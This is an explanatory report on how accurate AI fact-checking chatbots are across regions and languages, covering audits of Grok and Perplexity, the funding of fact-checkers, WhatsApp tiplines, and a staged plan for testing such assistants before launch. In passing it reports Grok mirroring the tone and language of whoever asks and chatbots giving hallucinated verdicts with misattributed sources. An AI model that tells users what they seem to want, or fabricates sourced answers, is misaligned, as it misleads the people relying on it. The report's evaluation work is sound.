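A rumour about Kenya can be hard to check even when it is in English, because evidence about Kenya may be scarce. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) used 600 statements that fact-checkers had assessed, 100 from each of six regions and half of them true. It compared models that saw only the statement, models that could search Wikipedia, and models that received the official fact-check. In all three conditions, the models judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. The gap was wider with Wikipedia than without, presumably because Wikipedia covers some regions more thoroughly than others.

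The study counts Asia-Pacific as part of the Global North, although its researchers acknowledge that the region spans both North and South. Counting it as Global South could widen or narrow the gap. The samples are also small enough that, if accuracy is around 80%, chance alone could produce a difference of six percentage points between two groups of 300 statements, or eleven between two individual regions.

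All the statements date from 2017 to 2023, before the models' training ended, so the answers may have been in their training data. Rothermel and colleagues found that accuracy drops on claims that appeared after a model's training data ends. Most of what a real assistant receives is new rumours, and to check those it has to search for what local journalists and fact-checkers have published. The models of early 2025 are out of date, but better models would still depend on that local coverage.

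### Grok, Perplexity and the news audits

The largest real-world use of AI fact-checking is on X, where people tag the chatbots Grok and Perplexity under a post to ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compares Grok-3 with three professional fact-checkers on a sample of 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of the study gave 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers, a much wider gap. With so few posts, the margin of error on each figure is about seven points. Grok's 42% disagreement rate is not an error rate, because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another almost as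 often. Many posts mix fact, opinion and exaggeration, and experts can reasonably disagree about them.

Wack and Warren studied a later sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. They gave 600 of these cases to Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding cases it could not resolve. This agreement is encouraging, but two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake. Users could rarely check the verdicts themselves, since only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

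Both samples contain only English requests, so they don't measure how accurate Grok was for most of its users, who write in other languages. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that English was the most common language but accounted for less than half. About 18% of the exchanges were requests to verify something.

Grok has fact-checked poorly during wars, when fake footage spreads faster than reporting. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how many X users turned to Grok in June 2025, as AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled war footage spread widely. Grok gave contradictory answers about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, denying the destruction in some replies and confirming it in others. The American and Israeli war with Iran from February to April 2026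 was a harder test. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports far more manipulated content, with far greater reach, than in earlier conflicts.

Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* concludes that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but advises strongly against trusting it on a single piece of breaking news or conflict imagery. In India, the fact-checkers at Alt News went further. Alt News' *You know nothing, Grok* argues that people cannot trust the bot with fact-checks, and points out that it tends to copy the tone and language of whoever is asking. (They also asked Grok whether it was dependable, and it said no, but a chatbot's description of itself is not a measurement.)

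The widest audit of AI assistants across languages, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covered news questions rather than rumours. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

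The EBU found the failures in every language and territory it tested. This doesn't show that language makes no difference, because nearly all the broadcasters were European or North American, and their languages are well supplied with news. An answer could also count as a failure because of a missing attribution, so the 20% figure is closer to an error rate than the 45%. The audit tested the versions of the assistants available in 2025, and the models have changed several times since. The BBC's part of the audit found some improvement over a round it had run months earlier.

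### The supply of fact-checks

An AI system that searches for evidence depends on people to publish it, and fewer fact-checking projects are now doing so. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. During 2025, ten projects opened and more than thirty stopped. India has about two dozen, or one for every 60 million people, while the United States has 61, or about one for every 6 million. Coverage is still spreading to new places, with Thibitisha Fact beginning to publish in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025 and The ClarityDesk in South Sudan.

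Money is the main problem for fact-checking organizations. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) surveyed 141 of them in 71 countries, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. More than a third had cut staff in 2025. On average, they received 34.3% of their revenue from Meta, which pays organizations to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

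Meta ended this programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write notes on misleading posts and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme still runs outside the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a help page updated on 9 September 2026, the company has begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Colombia and Argentina but not Brazil. It will publish notes there and move away from fact-checkers once it is confident the system works well. Meta says nothing is changing in other countries for now.

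The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta gave no timeline for the switch. The board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes themselves often rely on fact-checking. An AI assistant would also lose fact-checking it relies on if the fact-checkers closed.

Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the 50,000 notes that Americans have published in a year and a half with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the European Union in 2025. The two figures count different things, because Meta's software attaches one fact-check to every copy of a post it recognises. Mündges says each copy needs its own note, though Meta's page describes a way to extend a note to identical posts if enough contributors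 agree. Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme.

Which claims the notes cover matters more to an assistant than how many notes there are. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Notes may still appear on the rest, but for now an assistant that replaced AFP's articles with notes would lose its evidence on 97% of the Instagram posts.

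Even where fact-checks are plentiful, they leave true claims uncovered. Wack and Warren cite research finding that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on the American site Snopes rated a claim true or mostly true. If half of the posts that people doubt are true, as Grok's verdicts suggest, an assistant will often search for a confirmation that nobody published. A model that treats a missing confirmation as evidence that a claim is false would spread general scepticism, as some ordinary fact-checks already do.

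AI tools can't reach some published fact-checks. In the Fact-Checking Network's survey, 14.6% of organizations blocked AI companies' software from collecting their pages, and 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company. Fact-checkers are also putting more of their effort into short videos and WhatsApp channels. These suit their audiences but are harder than articles for search tools to find and read.

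AI systems increasingly write the corrections that other AI systems may retrieve. Mündges cites a finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the Community Notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. If one of them gets a local rumour wrong, an assistant that finds the note could mistake it for independent confirmation of its own guess.

### What wrong verdicts do to readers

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which Americans saw true and false political headlines, some with fact-checks from the version of ChatGPT then available. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did.

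The benefit disappeared because of the headlines that ChatGPT got wrong or was unsure about. When it labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it said it was unsure about a false headline, people believed it more, perhaps because they took the uncertainty as a sign that the headline might be true. Some participants could choose whether to see the AI's verdict. Those who did were more likely to share both true and false headlines, and more likely to believe false headlines but not true ones. This comparison is weaker evidence, since people who chose to look may have differed from those who didn't.

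In 2023, ChatGPT had no web search and was unsure about many true headlines, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current assistants err. It is still useful for understanding how readers respond to errors. Later results are better. In a preregistered experiment in *@Grok Is This True?*, verdicts from Grok and Perplexity moved Americans' beliefs towards the truth by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to verdicts labelled as Grok's, but not to Perplexity's, so an assistant's reputation may affect how much people benefit from its accuracy. An assistant run by a government or party could have the same problem in any country.

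A simple calculation shows how accurate an assistant has to be. Let a be the share of its verdicts that are correct, g the average gain from a correct verdict and h the average harm from a wrong one, both in points of belief. Then:

net benefit per verdict = a × g − (1 − a) × h

The table shows the result when a correct verdict moves belief 10 points towards the truth.

| Share of verdicts correct | Net benefit if a wrong verdict does 10 points of harm | Net benefit if it does 20 points of harm |
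| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The assistant does as much good as harm when its accuracy, a, equals h / (g + h), where g is the good a correct verdict does and h is the harm a wrong one does. If g and h are equal, this accuracy is 50%. If a wrong verdict does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, it is two thirds.

Experiments in which chatbots argued for and against conspiracy theories suggest that a wrong verdict shifts belief about as much as a correct one, but the consequences may not be equal. A mother who wrongly hears that a vaccine rumour is true may leave her daughter unprotected, while a mother who correctly hears that it is false might have vaccinated anyway. In a place where rumours have led to lynchings, the harm from a wrong verdict could be many times the benefit of a correct one.

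The formula assumes that the assistant always gives a verdict. If an assistant declined 43% of claims, as GPT-4o did, and was right about 90% of the rest, its net benefit would be 0.57 × (9 − 2), or about 4 points per claim, with 20 points of harm from each error. An assistant that answered every claim with 70% accuracy would have a net benefit of only 1 point. Declining is therefore often the better policy for local claims with little evidence, but the ChatGPT experiment shows that it can also do harm. If each "unsure" reply did 3 points of harm, the cautious assistant's benefit would fall to about 2.7 points. An assistant might reduce that harm by telling the woman in Kano that the photograph is four years old and that it has found no evidence either way about the shooting.

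Average results can also hide poor results in some languages. If an assistant is right 95% of the time in English, which 80% of its users speak, and 65% of the time in Hausa, which the rest speak, its overall accuracy is 89%. If each correct verdict does 10 points of good and each error does 20 points of harm, the average net benefit is 6.7 points per verdict. That average combines a benefit of 8.5 points for English speakers with a loss of 0.5 points for Hausa speakers, who would be slightly better off not asking.

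## What evidence an AI fact-checking assistant needs before launch

Fact-checkers in Brazil, Nigeria and India already offer AI chatbots to the public. Their published accounts describe testing but no randomized trial. WhatsApp has also restricted which chatbots may use its platform. The evidence an operator should need before launching another chatbot depends on what these services do, how many people use them and what those people would use instead.

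### Tiplines and chatbots already in use

According to Meta, fact-checking on WhatsApp relies on users sending in doubtful claims. Many of the tiplines that receive them run on Check, software made by the non-profit Meedan. Meedan's *Insights from 5,700 fact-checks on the WhatsApp Business API* describes how the software sorts incoming messages, recognises reworded versions of the same claim, and sends users an existing fact-check if there is one. New claims go to a person, and people write the verdicts that the software sends.

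Meedan's *Check* lists 58 tiplines, 143,631 users, and 34 languages and dialects for 2025, an average of about 2,500 users per tipline. A Nigerian civil society group that used Check during state elections in 2024 received about 15 claims a day, according to mySociety, a British civic technology charity.

Since November 2023, the Brazilian fact-checking organization Aos Fatos has used an AI chatbot, FátimaGPT, to answer readers' questions. It searches the Aos Fatos archive, passes the most relevant paragraphs to an OpenAI model, and returns a written answer with sources and dates. The older bot, which had over 75,000 users, replied with links. Nieman Lab's *This Brazilian fact-checking org uses a ChatGPT-esque bot to answer reader questions* (2024) reports Aos Fatos's own results from the first few weeks. Staff rated 94% of the answers they analysed as adequate. The other 6% missed information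 that was in the archive, and none contained a factual mistake.

Outside testers found more problems with FátimaGPT. *Essa informação é verdadeira ou não, Fátima?* (Pessôa Neto and Bomfim, 2024) reports a test of the bot on 46 claims that another fact-checker, Lupa, had examined during the 2024 floods in southern Brazil. The bot did not understand six questions, mostly about rumours that had spread only as images or videos, and it had no data on eight. Four of the remaining 32 answers were possible hallucinations. When asked whether floodwater had reached the top of a wall in Porto Alegre, the bot said yes and cited a fact-check about a video of animals in Mexico.

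Four out of 32 is one in eight, but with so few answers the true rate could be from about 4% to 29%. Lupa had rated 41 of the 46 claims false and only one true, so the test cannot show how often FátimaGPT rejects true news. The test does show that an operator's own figures may not predict how a chatbot handles a disaster its archive covers poorly.

The Nigerian fact-checking organization Dubawa launched a WhatsApp chatbot in May 2024 that answers from trusted sites and prioritizes published fact-checks. In an undated article, Dubawa reports more than 1,100 requests from over 250 people and acknowledges low engagement. GIJN's *How Journalism Groups in Africa Are Building AI Tools to Aid Investigations* quotes a Dubawa manager who puts the number of users at over 1,000. Someone may have confused requests with users, or the figures may come from different dates.

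In *Multi-Method Analysis of Locally Built Artificial Intelligence Models Designed for Journalists* (Elega, Mohammed and Babatunde, 2026), fifteen Nigerian journalists tried four local AI tools. Dubawa's chatbot did best. Most of its answers were accurate, though it could give generic replies to new or unusually worded claims. MyAIFactChecker could not confirm a filmmaker's death that most reputable Nigerian news sites had already reported. The journalists could not access a third fact-checking tool, ChatVE. Tribune Online's *Initiative launches chatbot to fight fake news targeting women in Nigerian politics* reports that MyAIFactChecker now also works on WhatsApp, in English, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo.

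The Quint, an Indian news site, worked with Meedan to build a chatbot that answers in English and Hindi. It draws on about 200 recent stories and cannot yet process images. If it finds no answer, it alerts journalists. The Quint has also kept its older tipline open.

These accounts count users, languages and answers. None of them measured whether people who used a chatbot ended up with more accurate beliefs.

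### What WhatsApp allows

In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced new terms for businesses that use the app to reach customers. The terms, quoted in Dataconomy (2025), bar "AI Providers" from offering language models, general-purpose assistants or similar technology through WhatsApp's business service when that is the main thing they offer. Meta alone decides who counts as an AI provider and what counts as the main thing they offer.

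The terms took effect on 15 January 2026, but regulators have forced exceptions. *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp* (Moon, 2026) reports the European Commission's order of June 2026. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists Brazil, Türkiye and most of Europe as places where outside companies may now offer general-purpose assistants. India, Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia are not on the list.

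A fact-checker's chatbot that only shares the organization's own articles probably falls outside Meta's ban on general-purpose AI assistants on WhatsApp, because the AI is incidental to the journalism. A bot that searches the web and judges any claim looks much more like a general-purpose assistant. Meta seems to tolerate some of these bots, since a Nigerian one that offers to verify text, images and voice notes was running on WhatsApp in March 2026. Anyone planning such a service should still ask Meta for a written answer before spending money on trials.

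Since 1 October 2026, WhatsApp has also charged businesses for ordinary replies after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number. A tipline that receives 15 claims a day and sends three messages about each would send 1,350 a month. According to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), WhatsApp stops delivering replies after the thousandth if the operator has not set up a way to pay. A small charity's tipline could therefore stop replying in the last week of an election campaign.

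### Whether to wait for a trial

One view is that nobody should launch an AI fact-checking assistant in a country before a randomized trial there has shown that it helps. Chatbots persuade people about as well when they are wrong as when they are right, and the lasting reductions in conspiracy belief come from American participants who wrote in English. Mistakes are also harder to notice because a chatbot's answer goes to one person, while thousands may read a published fact-check and any of them can complain about an error. After a full launch it is harder to find a comparison group that has never used the assistant.

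The main objection is that trials take too long. If a trial takes a year, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the results are out. Small organizations also can't afford large trials, so a rule requiring them would leave fact-checking to big companies.

Supporters of launching with monitoring argue that people will ask a chatbot anyway, so a fact-checking assistant should be compared with the general chatbots they already use. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio asked AI systems questions about that year's election, such as whom to vote for. Only 12% of answers directed people to official sources such as the electoral court. Perplexity gave sources in 92% of its answers but also had the highest hallucination rate, 15%, and it claimed that Brazil would have no presidential election in 2026. A local assistant that made fewer mistakes would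 be an improvement even if it were far from perfect.

This argument is strongest for people who already use chatbots. The low-income Pakistanis interviewed by Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, came across news while scrolling through TikTok or Facebook, and when they doubted it they asked elders, educated relatives or religious leaders. For them, a new assistant might replace a knowledgeable relative's advice rather than a worse chatbot. Monitoring also records what the assistant replied but not what people believed afterwards.

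The most cautious view is that AI should only support human fact-checkers. Software can sort messages, transcribe recordings and find earlier fact-checks, and a person has a chance to catch its mistakes before anyone receives a new verdict. A named organization is then responsible for every verdict. A small team could also examine 15 claims a day, which weakens the claim that only AI can handle current demand.

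Human checking is slow, however. Indian fact-checkers have generally needed a couple of days to debunk a new claim sent to a tipline. WhatsApp lets an organization write freely to a user for only 24 hours after the user's last message. After that, it can send only template messages, which it usually has to pay for. Many verdicts would therefore be ready only after the 24 hours had passed, and perhaps after the rumour had caused harm.

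The evidence needed depends on what the assistant does. If it only matches messages to human-written fact-checks, the main risk is a wrong match, and the operator can launch after testing accuracy and comprehension. If it writes its own verdicts on new claims, it also needs evidence from a randomized trial. Claims that could start violence or keep someone from getting urgent medical care should go to a person until the assistant has an excellent record on them.

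### The evidence, stage by stage

The cheapest tests should come first, because a failure there saves the cost of the later ones.

| Stage | What to measure | Comparison | Result that should stop the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Verdicts on new claims, half of them true, by language and claim type | Independent verdicts from two local fact-checkers | The error rate could exceed the break-even rate (in one language: drop that language) |
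| Comprehension | What people with little schooling think the answer meant | A fact-checker's voice message | More than one in ten still take away the wrong verdict after a redesign |
| Randomized trial | Belief in true and false claims | No correction, and a plain written fact-check | No useful gain over no correction, lower belief in true claims, or clearly worse results than the written text |
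| Unaided follow-up | Judgement of old and new claims without the assistant | The same two groups | Users judge claims worse than people who had no correction |
| Uptake | Who sends claims, and how often | The existing tipline | Hardly any of the intended users have tried it after six months |
| Harms | Data kept, legal demands, bias between parties | A tipline run by people | The operator cannot protect users' identities or refuse political instructions |
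| Monitoring | Random samples of real answers | Local fact-checkers | Errors rise above the limit set before launch |

### How many claims to test

The test should use recent claims that people sent to tiplines, in their original languages and formats, and that have no published fact-check yet. The two fact-checkers should give their verdicts before they see the assistant's. They will sometimes disagree, as professionals did on about four in ten posts on X, so the results should list disputed claims separately.

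Suppose an assistant will serve speakers of English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, who send typed rumours, captioned photographs, videos, voice notes and screenshots of documents. Testing it on 60 claims of each kind in each language would take 300 claims per language and 1,200 in total. Results for voice notes need to be reported separately, because one Nigerian journalist told GIJN that Dubawa's audio tool struggled with a clip that mixed English and Hausa, even in the English parts.

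If the assistant makes no errors on the 60 Hausa voice notes, its true error rate on such notes could still be about 5%. An assistant with that error rate would get all 60 right about once in twenty tests, because 0.95^60 is about 0.05. With no errors in 300 claims, the true rate could still be about 1%. Dividing three by the number of claims gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm errors do. If a wrong verdict does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant's total harm equals its total benefit at an error rate of about 9%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below this limit, testers could accept at most one error in 60 claims, or 18 in 300. An assistant with a true error rate of 3%, well below the limit, would still fail the 60-claim test more than half the time but would almost always pass the 300-claim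 test.

Testers should count true claims marked false separately from false claims marked true, because an assistant that called everything false would do well on a test like the one with FátimaGPT. They should also count "insufficient evidence" answers separately. Otherwise an assistant could look very accurate by answering only the easy questions.

### Whether people understand the answer

An assistant's answer can be correct and still mislead the user. DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more when an AI said it was unsure about them, so answers like "I found no evidence either way" need as much testing as answers like "this is false".

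To test comprehension, an interviewer could play the assistant's voice reply to someone who reads little, then ask what she would tell her sister about the rumour. Her answer would show whether she had understood the verdict. Asking whether she liked the reply would not show this, because people may like an answer they have misunderstood.

Sohail and colleagues designed a prototype assistant with low-income adults in Pakistan, and 15 people then tried it. Participants accepted it readily, but that doesn't show that they understood its verdicts. Even if all 15 had understood every answer, up to 18% of similar users might still misunderstand. Testing 60 people in each language would lower that limit to 5% if all of them understood.

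The interviews in Pakistan also suggest what to test. People forwarded warnings because they felt a duty to protect their families, and some regretted sharing something false. Replies that users can forward to the same relatives would fit this habit, but the test should then include the relatives, who have not seen the original question. One man said that after seeing so many lies, "it becomes difficult to believe even the truth". An assistant that focuses on false claims could easily make this distrust worse.

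### The randomized trial

The trial should compare three groups: one that receives no correction, one that receives a plain written fact-check, and one that uses the assistant. The third group should use the real assistant on claims spreading in their area and see its mistakes. If researchers remove the wrong answers first, the trial measures how persuasive a perfect assistant would be. People who struggle to read should hear the written fact-check from an interviewer or a recording.

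Detecting an effect of d = 0.10 with 80% power takes about 1,570 people per group (15.7 / d²), or about 4,700 for three groups. Asking participants to rate similar claims beforehand can reduce the number needed. If their earlier ratings correlate at 0.5 with their later ones, about 1,180 per group would be enough.

Showing that the assistant beats a written fact-check is much harder. In the American, Indian and Singaporean trial, the chatbot's effect on discernment was only d = 0.055 larger than the written text's. Detecting a difference that small takes about 5,200 people per group. Many operators should aim to show only that the assistant is not much worse than the written text, because they mainly want it to answer claims that no article covers. If the two work equally well, 1,570 people per group are usually enough to rule out a disadvantage as large as 0.10.

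Researchers should write down the stopping rule before they see any results. With 1,570 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. If the operator needs a gain of at least 0.10 to justify the cost, the project should end when the estimated gain is below 0.03, because the whole interval would then fall below 0.10. A drop in belief in true claims should count against the assistant even if overall discernment rises.

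Some operators would prefer to invite a random half of the public to use the assistant and then survey everyone. This design measures the effect of a real launch, but if only one invited person in ten used the assistant, researchers would need 157,000 people per group to detect a gain of 0.10 among those users. Assigning whole villages to one group also increases the sample needed, though by less. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a trial that interviewed 20 people in each village might need twice as many participants as one that assigned people individually.

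The same people should judge claims again without the assistant, about a week later and again after several months. If 30% drop out, researchers need to start with about 2,240 per group to keep 1,570. The follow-up should include both the claims people asked about and claims they have never seen. An assistant that corrects single claims without teaching a general skill can still be useful, but its operator should not advertise it as media literacy training. If users become worse at judging new claims than people who received no corrections, the assistant is doing harm, and users who are satisfied with it won't notice.

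### Uptake, privacy and pressure

The people who most need an assistant may be the least likely to ask it anything. Dubawa has 250 users in a country of more than 200 million people. Speed could help. One Pakistani interviewee said checking a story against news channels took 15 to 20 minutes, and Dubawa has cut its chatbot's checking time to five seconds. But people who come across news by accident while scrolling may never think to ask.

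An operator should therefore decide before launch whom the assistant is for, then find out who uses it. User logs record how many people ask questions but little about their schooling or prior beliefs. A short optional question about schooling, and a household survey in a few target areas, would show whether the service reaches new people or only those who already read fact-checks. If the tipline reaches new people better, the operator should fund that instead.

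Asking a fact-checker a question can be dangerous. A person who sends in a rumour about soldiers shooting villagers reveals that she has seen it and may believe it. Dubawa's privacy policy (2026) allows it to store messages and the data that WhatsApp supplies automatically, with no fixed date for deleting them. It can also share information with technical providers or where the law requires it. Such terms are common, but they would not protect her from a government that demanded the records.

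Elega and colleagues found that most of the Nigerian teams also relied on OpenAI's models, so users' questions may leave the country. Before launch, operators should separate messages from phone numbers, delete the numbers within days, and have a lawyer explain what the police could demand. If the police could demand everything, the assistant should not accept claims about the security forces.

Political control may be harder to detect. In March 2026 a Nigerian entrepreneur launched BAT-BOT AI, the bot already running on WhatsApp, to counter misinformation about President Bola Tinubu's re-election bid. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) quotes him calling it a civic information and fact-verification platform dedicated to the president. It answers in English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, more Nigerian languages than some independent tools offer. Its support for Tinubu is open, but a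 party could run the same service under a neutral name.

Some Brazilians already test FátimaGPT for bias by asking it the same question about President Lula and his rival Jair Bolsonaro. Auditors could do this with hundreds of pairs of claims that differ only in the party named and have equally strong evidence. Most pairs should get the same verdict. If 20 pairs got different verdicts and 15 of those favoured the same party, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because an unbiased assistant would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The operator should also publish who funds it and every request from officials to change an answer.

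Depending on one platform is also a risk. ChatVE began as a fact-checking tool inside X, and its team had to abandon that version when X raised the price of access. An assistant that people have learned to rely on could disappear the same way, so the operator needs another channel, such as Telegram or a phone line, before launch.

### After launch

A new rumour, a change of model or a war can make an accurate assistant unreliable, so operators should draw a random sample of real answers every week and have local fact-checkers judge them. Outsiders can do similar work with their own questions, as ITS Rio did when it audited AI systems in March 2026 and again in May, about two months after new rules from the electoral court took effect.

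Suppose an assistant normally makes mistakes in 3% of its answers, and fact-checkers examine 60 answers a week in each language. The operator could pause automatic verdicts in a language whenever the fact-checkers find five or more errors in a week. This would cause a false alarm about once in thirty weeks in each language. If the error rate rose to 10%, the rule would trigger a pause within one week 73% of the time and within two weeks 93% of the time. After any change of model, the operator should repeat the full accuracy test without waiting for errors to appear.

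For a service that receives 15 claims a day, 60 answers would be more than half of the week's total. A person could approve every answer before it went out almost as easily, which is a good reason for small services to keep humans in charge.

### Published frameworks

Medicine has long tested new treatments in a similar order, starting with small safety studies, followed by larger randomized trials and then surveillance after approval. Guidelines for medical AI follow the same idea. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in real clinics, while CONSORT-AI covers randomized trials, in which researchers should state which version of the system they tested and analyse its errors. In international development, the Agency Fund, a non-profit funder, evaluates at four levels: the model's answers, people's use of the product, changes in what users think and do, and effects on their lives.

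These frameworks leave out some of what fact-checking requires. Patients often get a medical AI system's output through a doctor, while the public uses a fact-checking chatbot directly. There is also no particular reason for medical guidelines to cover whether a system makes people doubt true statements or whether a ruling party controls it.

Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, developed a framework for health chatbots from eight workshops with Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain. They concluded that designers cannot separate culture from economics, politics, geography and local logistics. The framework would help a team decide what to ask in its comprehension tests, but it doesn't set pass marks, so two teams could both follow it and disagree about whether a chatbot was ready. Peters and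 colleagues also cite a review of health AI in poorer countries, which found that poor adaptation to local contexts was among the most common problems and called for more evaluation.

### What it costs and who should pay

The figures below are for the four-language assistant. They assume, as illustrative guesses, that a fact-checker needs an hour per claim and earns $10 an hour, a comprehension interview costs $20, and each trial participant costs $5.

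| Item | Size | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy test | 1,200 claims, two fact-checkers each | $24,000 |
| Comprehension test | 60 people in each language | $4,800 |
| Randomized trial and follow-up | 6,720 people at the start | $33,600 |
| Weekly monitoring for a year | 60 answers a week in each language | $124,800 |

Monitoring the assistant properly for a year after launch costs about twice as much as all the tests before launch. Sampling monthly would cut the cost to about $28,800, but a serious fault could then go unnoticed for weeks. Face-to-face interviews in villages would cost far more than $5 each.

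The trial would cost a company with a million users about 3 cents per user. It would cost a service with 250 users $134 per user, and it would need 27 times as many participants as the service has users. It makes little sense to require the same evidence from both. Small fact-checking organizations should have to pass the accuracy, comprehension and privacy tests, and a shared trial could test one common design for many of them.

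Running costs are also significant for small teams. The co-founder of ChatJourno, another Nigerian tool, told Elega and colleagues that access to a language model would cost about $490 a month, close to a million naira. Meta estimates that 10,000 replies in Brazil from an advanced outside AI model cost about $968, including $68 for WhatsApp delivery. Meta sells a competing AI agent and has an interest in making outside models look expensive, but the AI probably still costs much more than the delivery.

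A company that earns money from an assistant should pay for all of its tests. Donors should pay for charities' tests, since they already help pay to build the tools, as the US State Department did with MyAIFactChecker. Whoever pays should not choose the claims used in the tests or be able to block publication. An independent university or fact-checking network could hold the money, select the claims and publish every result.

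### When one country's evidence can stand in for another's

An assistant's accuracy should be tested again in each new country, because it depends on the language and on what local journalists have published. Comprehension results don't transfer between people with different levels of schooling, even within one country. Uptake depends on who introduces the assistant, and the legal risks depend on the government. All of these need local evidence, which is relatively cheap to gather except for long-term monitoring.

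The effect of a correct and understood answer on belief is more likely to transfer between countries. Fixed corrections lowered false belief across many countries, and Indians and Americans who took in Facebook's tips gained about equally from them. A trial in Kenya might be reasonable evidence for Tanzania if the assistant works equally well in Swahili in both countries, arrives through the same app, and comes from a sender that people trust about as much. It would be weak evidence for a country where the ruling party runs the service.

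Proving that the effect is the same in two countries is usually too expensive. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between the countries takes about 3,140 people per group in each country, twice as many as detecting an effect of 0.10 in one country. With two groups per country, the total is about 12,600 people.

A small local trial can check whether evidence from other countries is badly wrong. Suppose trials abroad give an average effect of 0.10, and the true effect in any one country is typically within about 0.05 of that average. A local trial with 400 people per group then estimates the effect at zero, with a standard error of 0.07. Weighting each source by its precision gives the foreign evidence two-thirds of the weight and the local trial one-third, for a combined estimate of about 0.07. The assistant probably still helps, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.15, so the operator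 should enlarge the local trial before letting the assistant issue its own verdicts.
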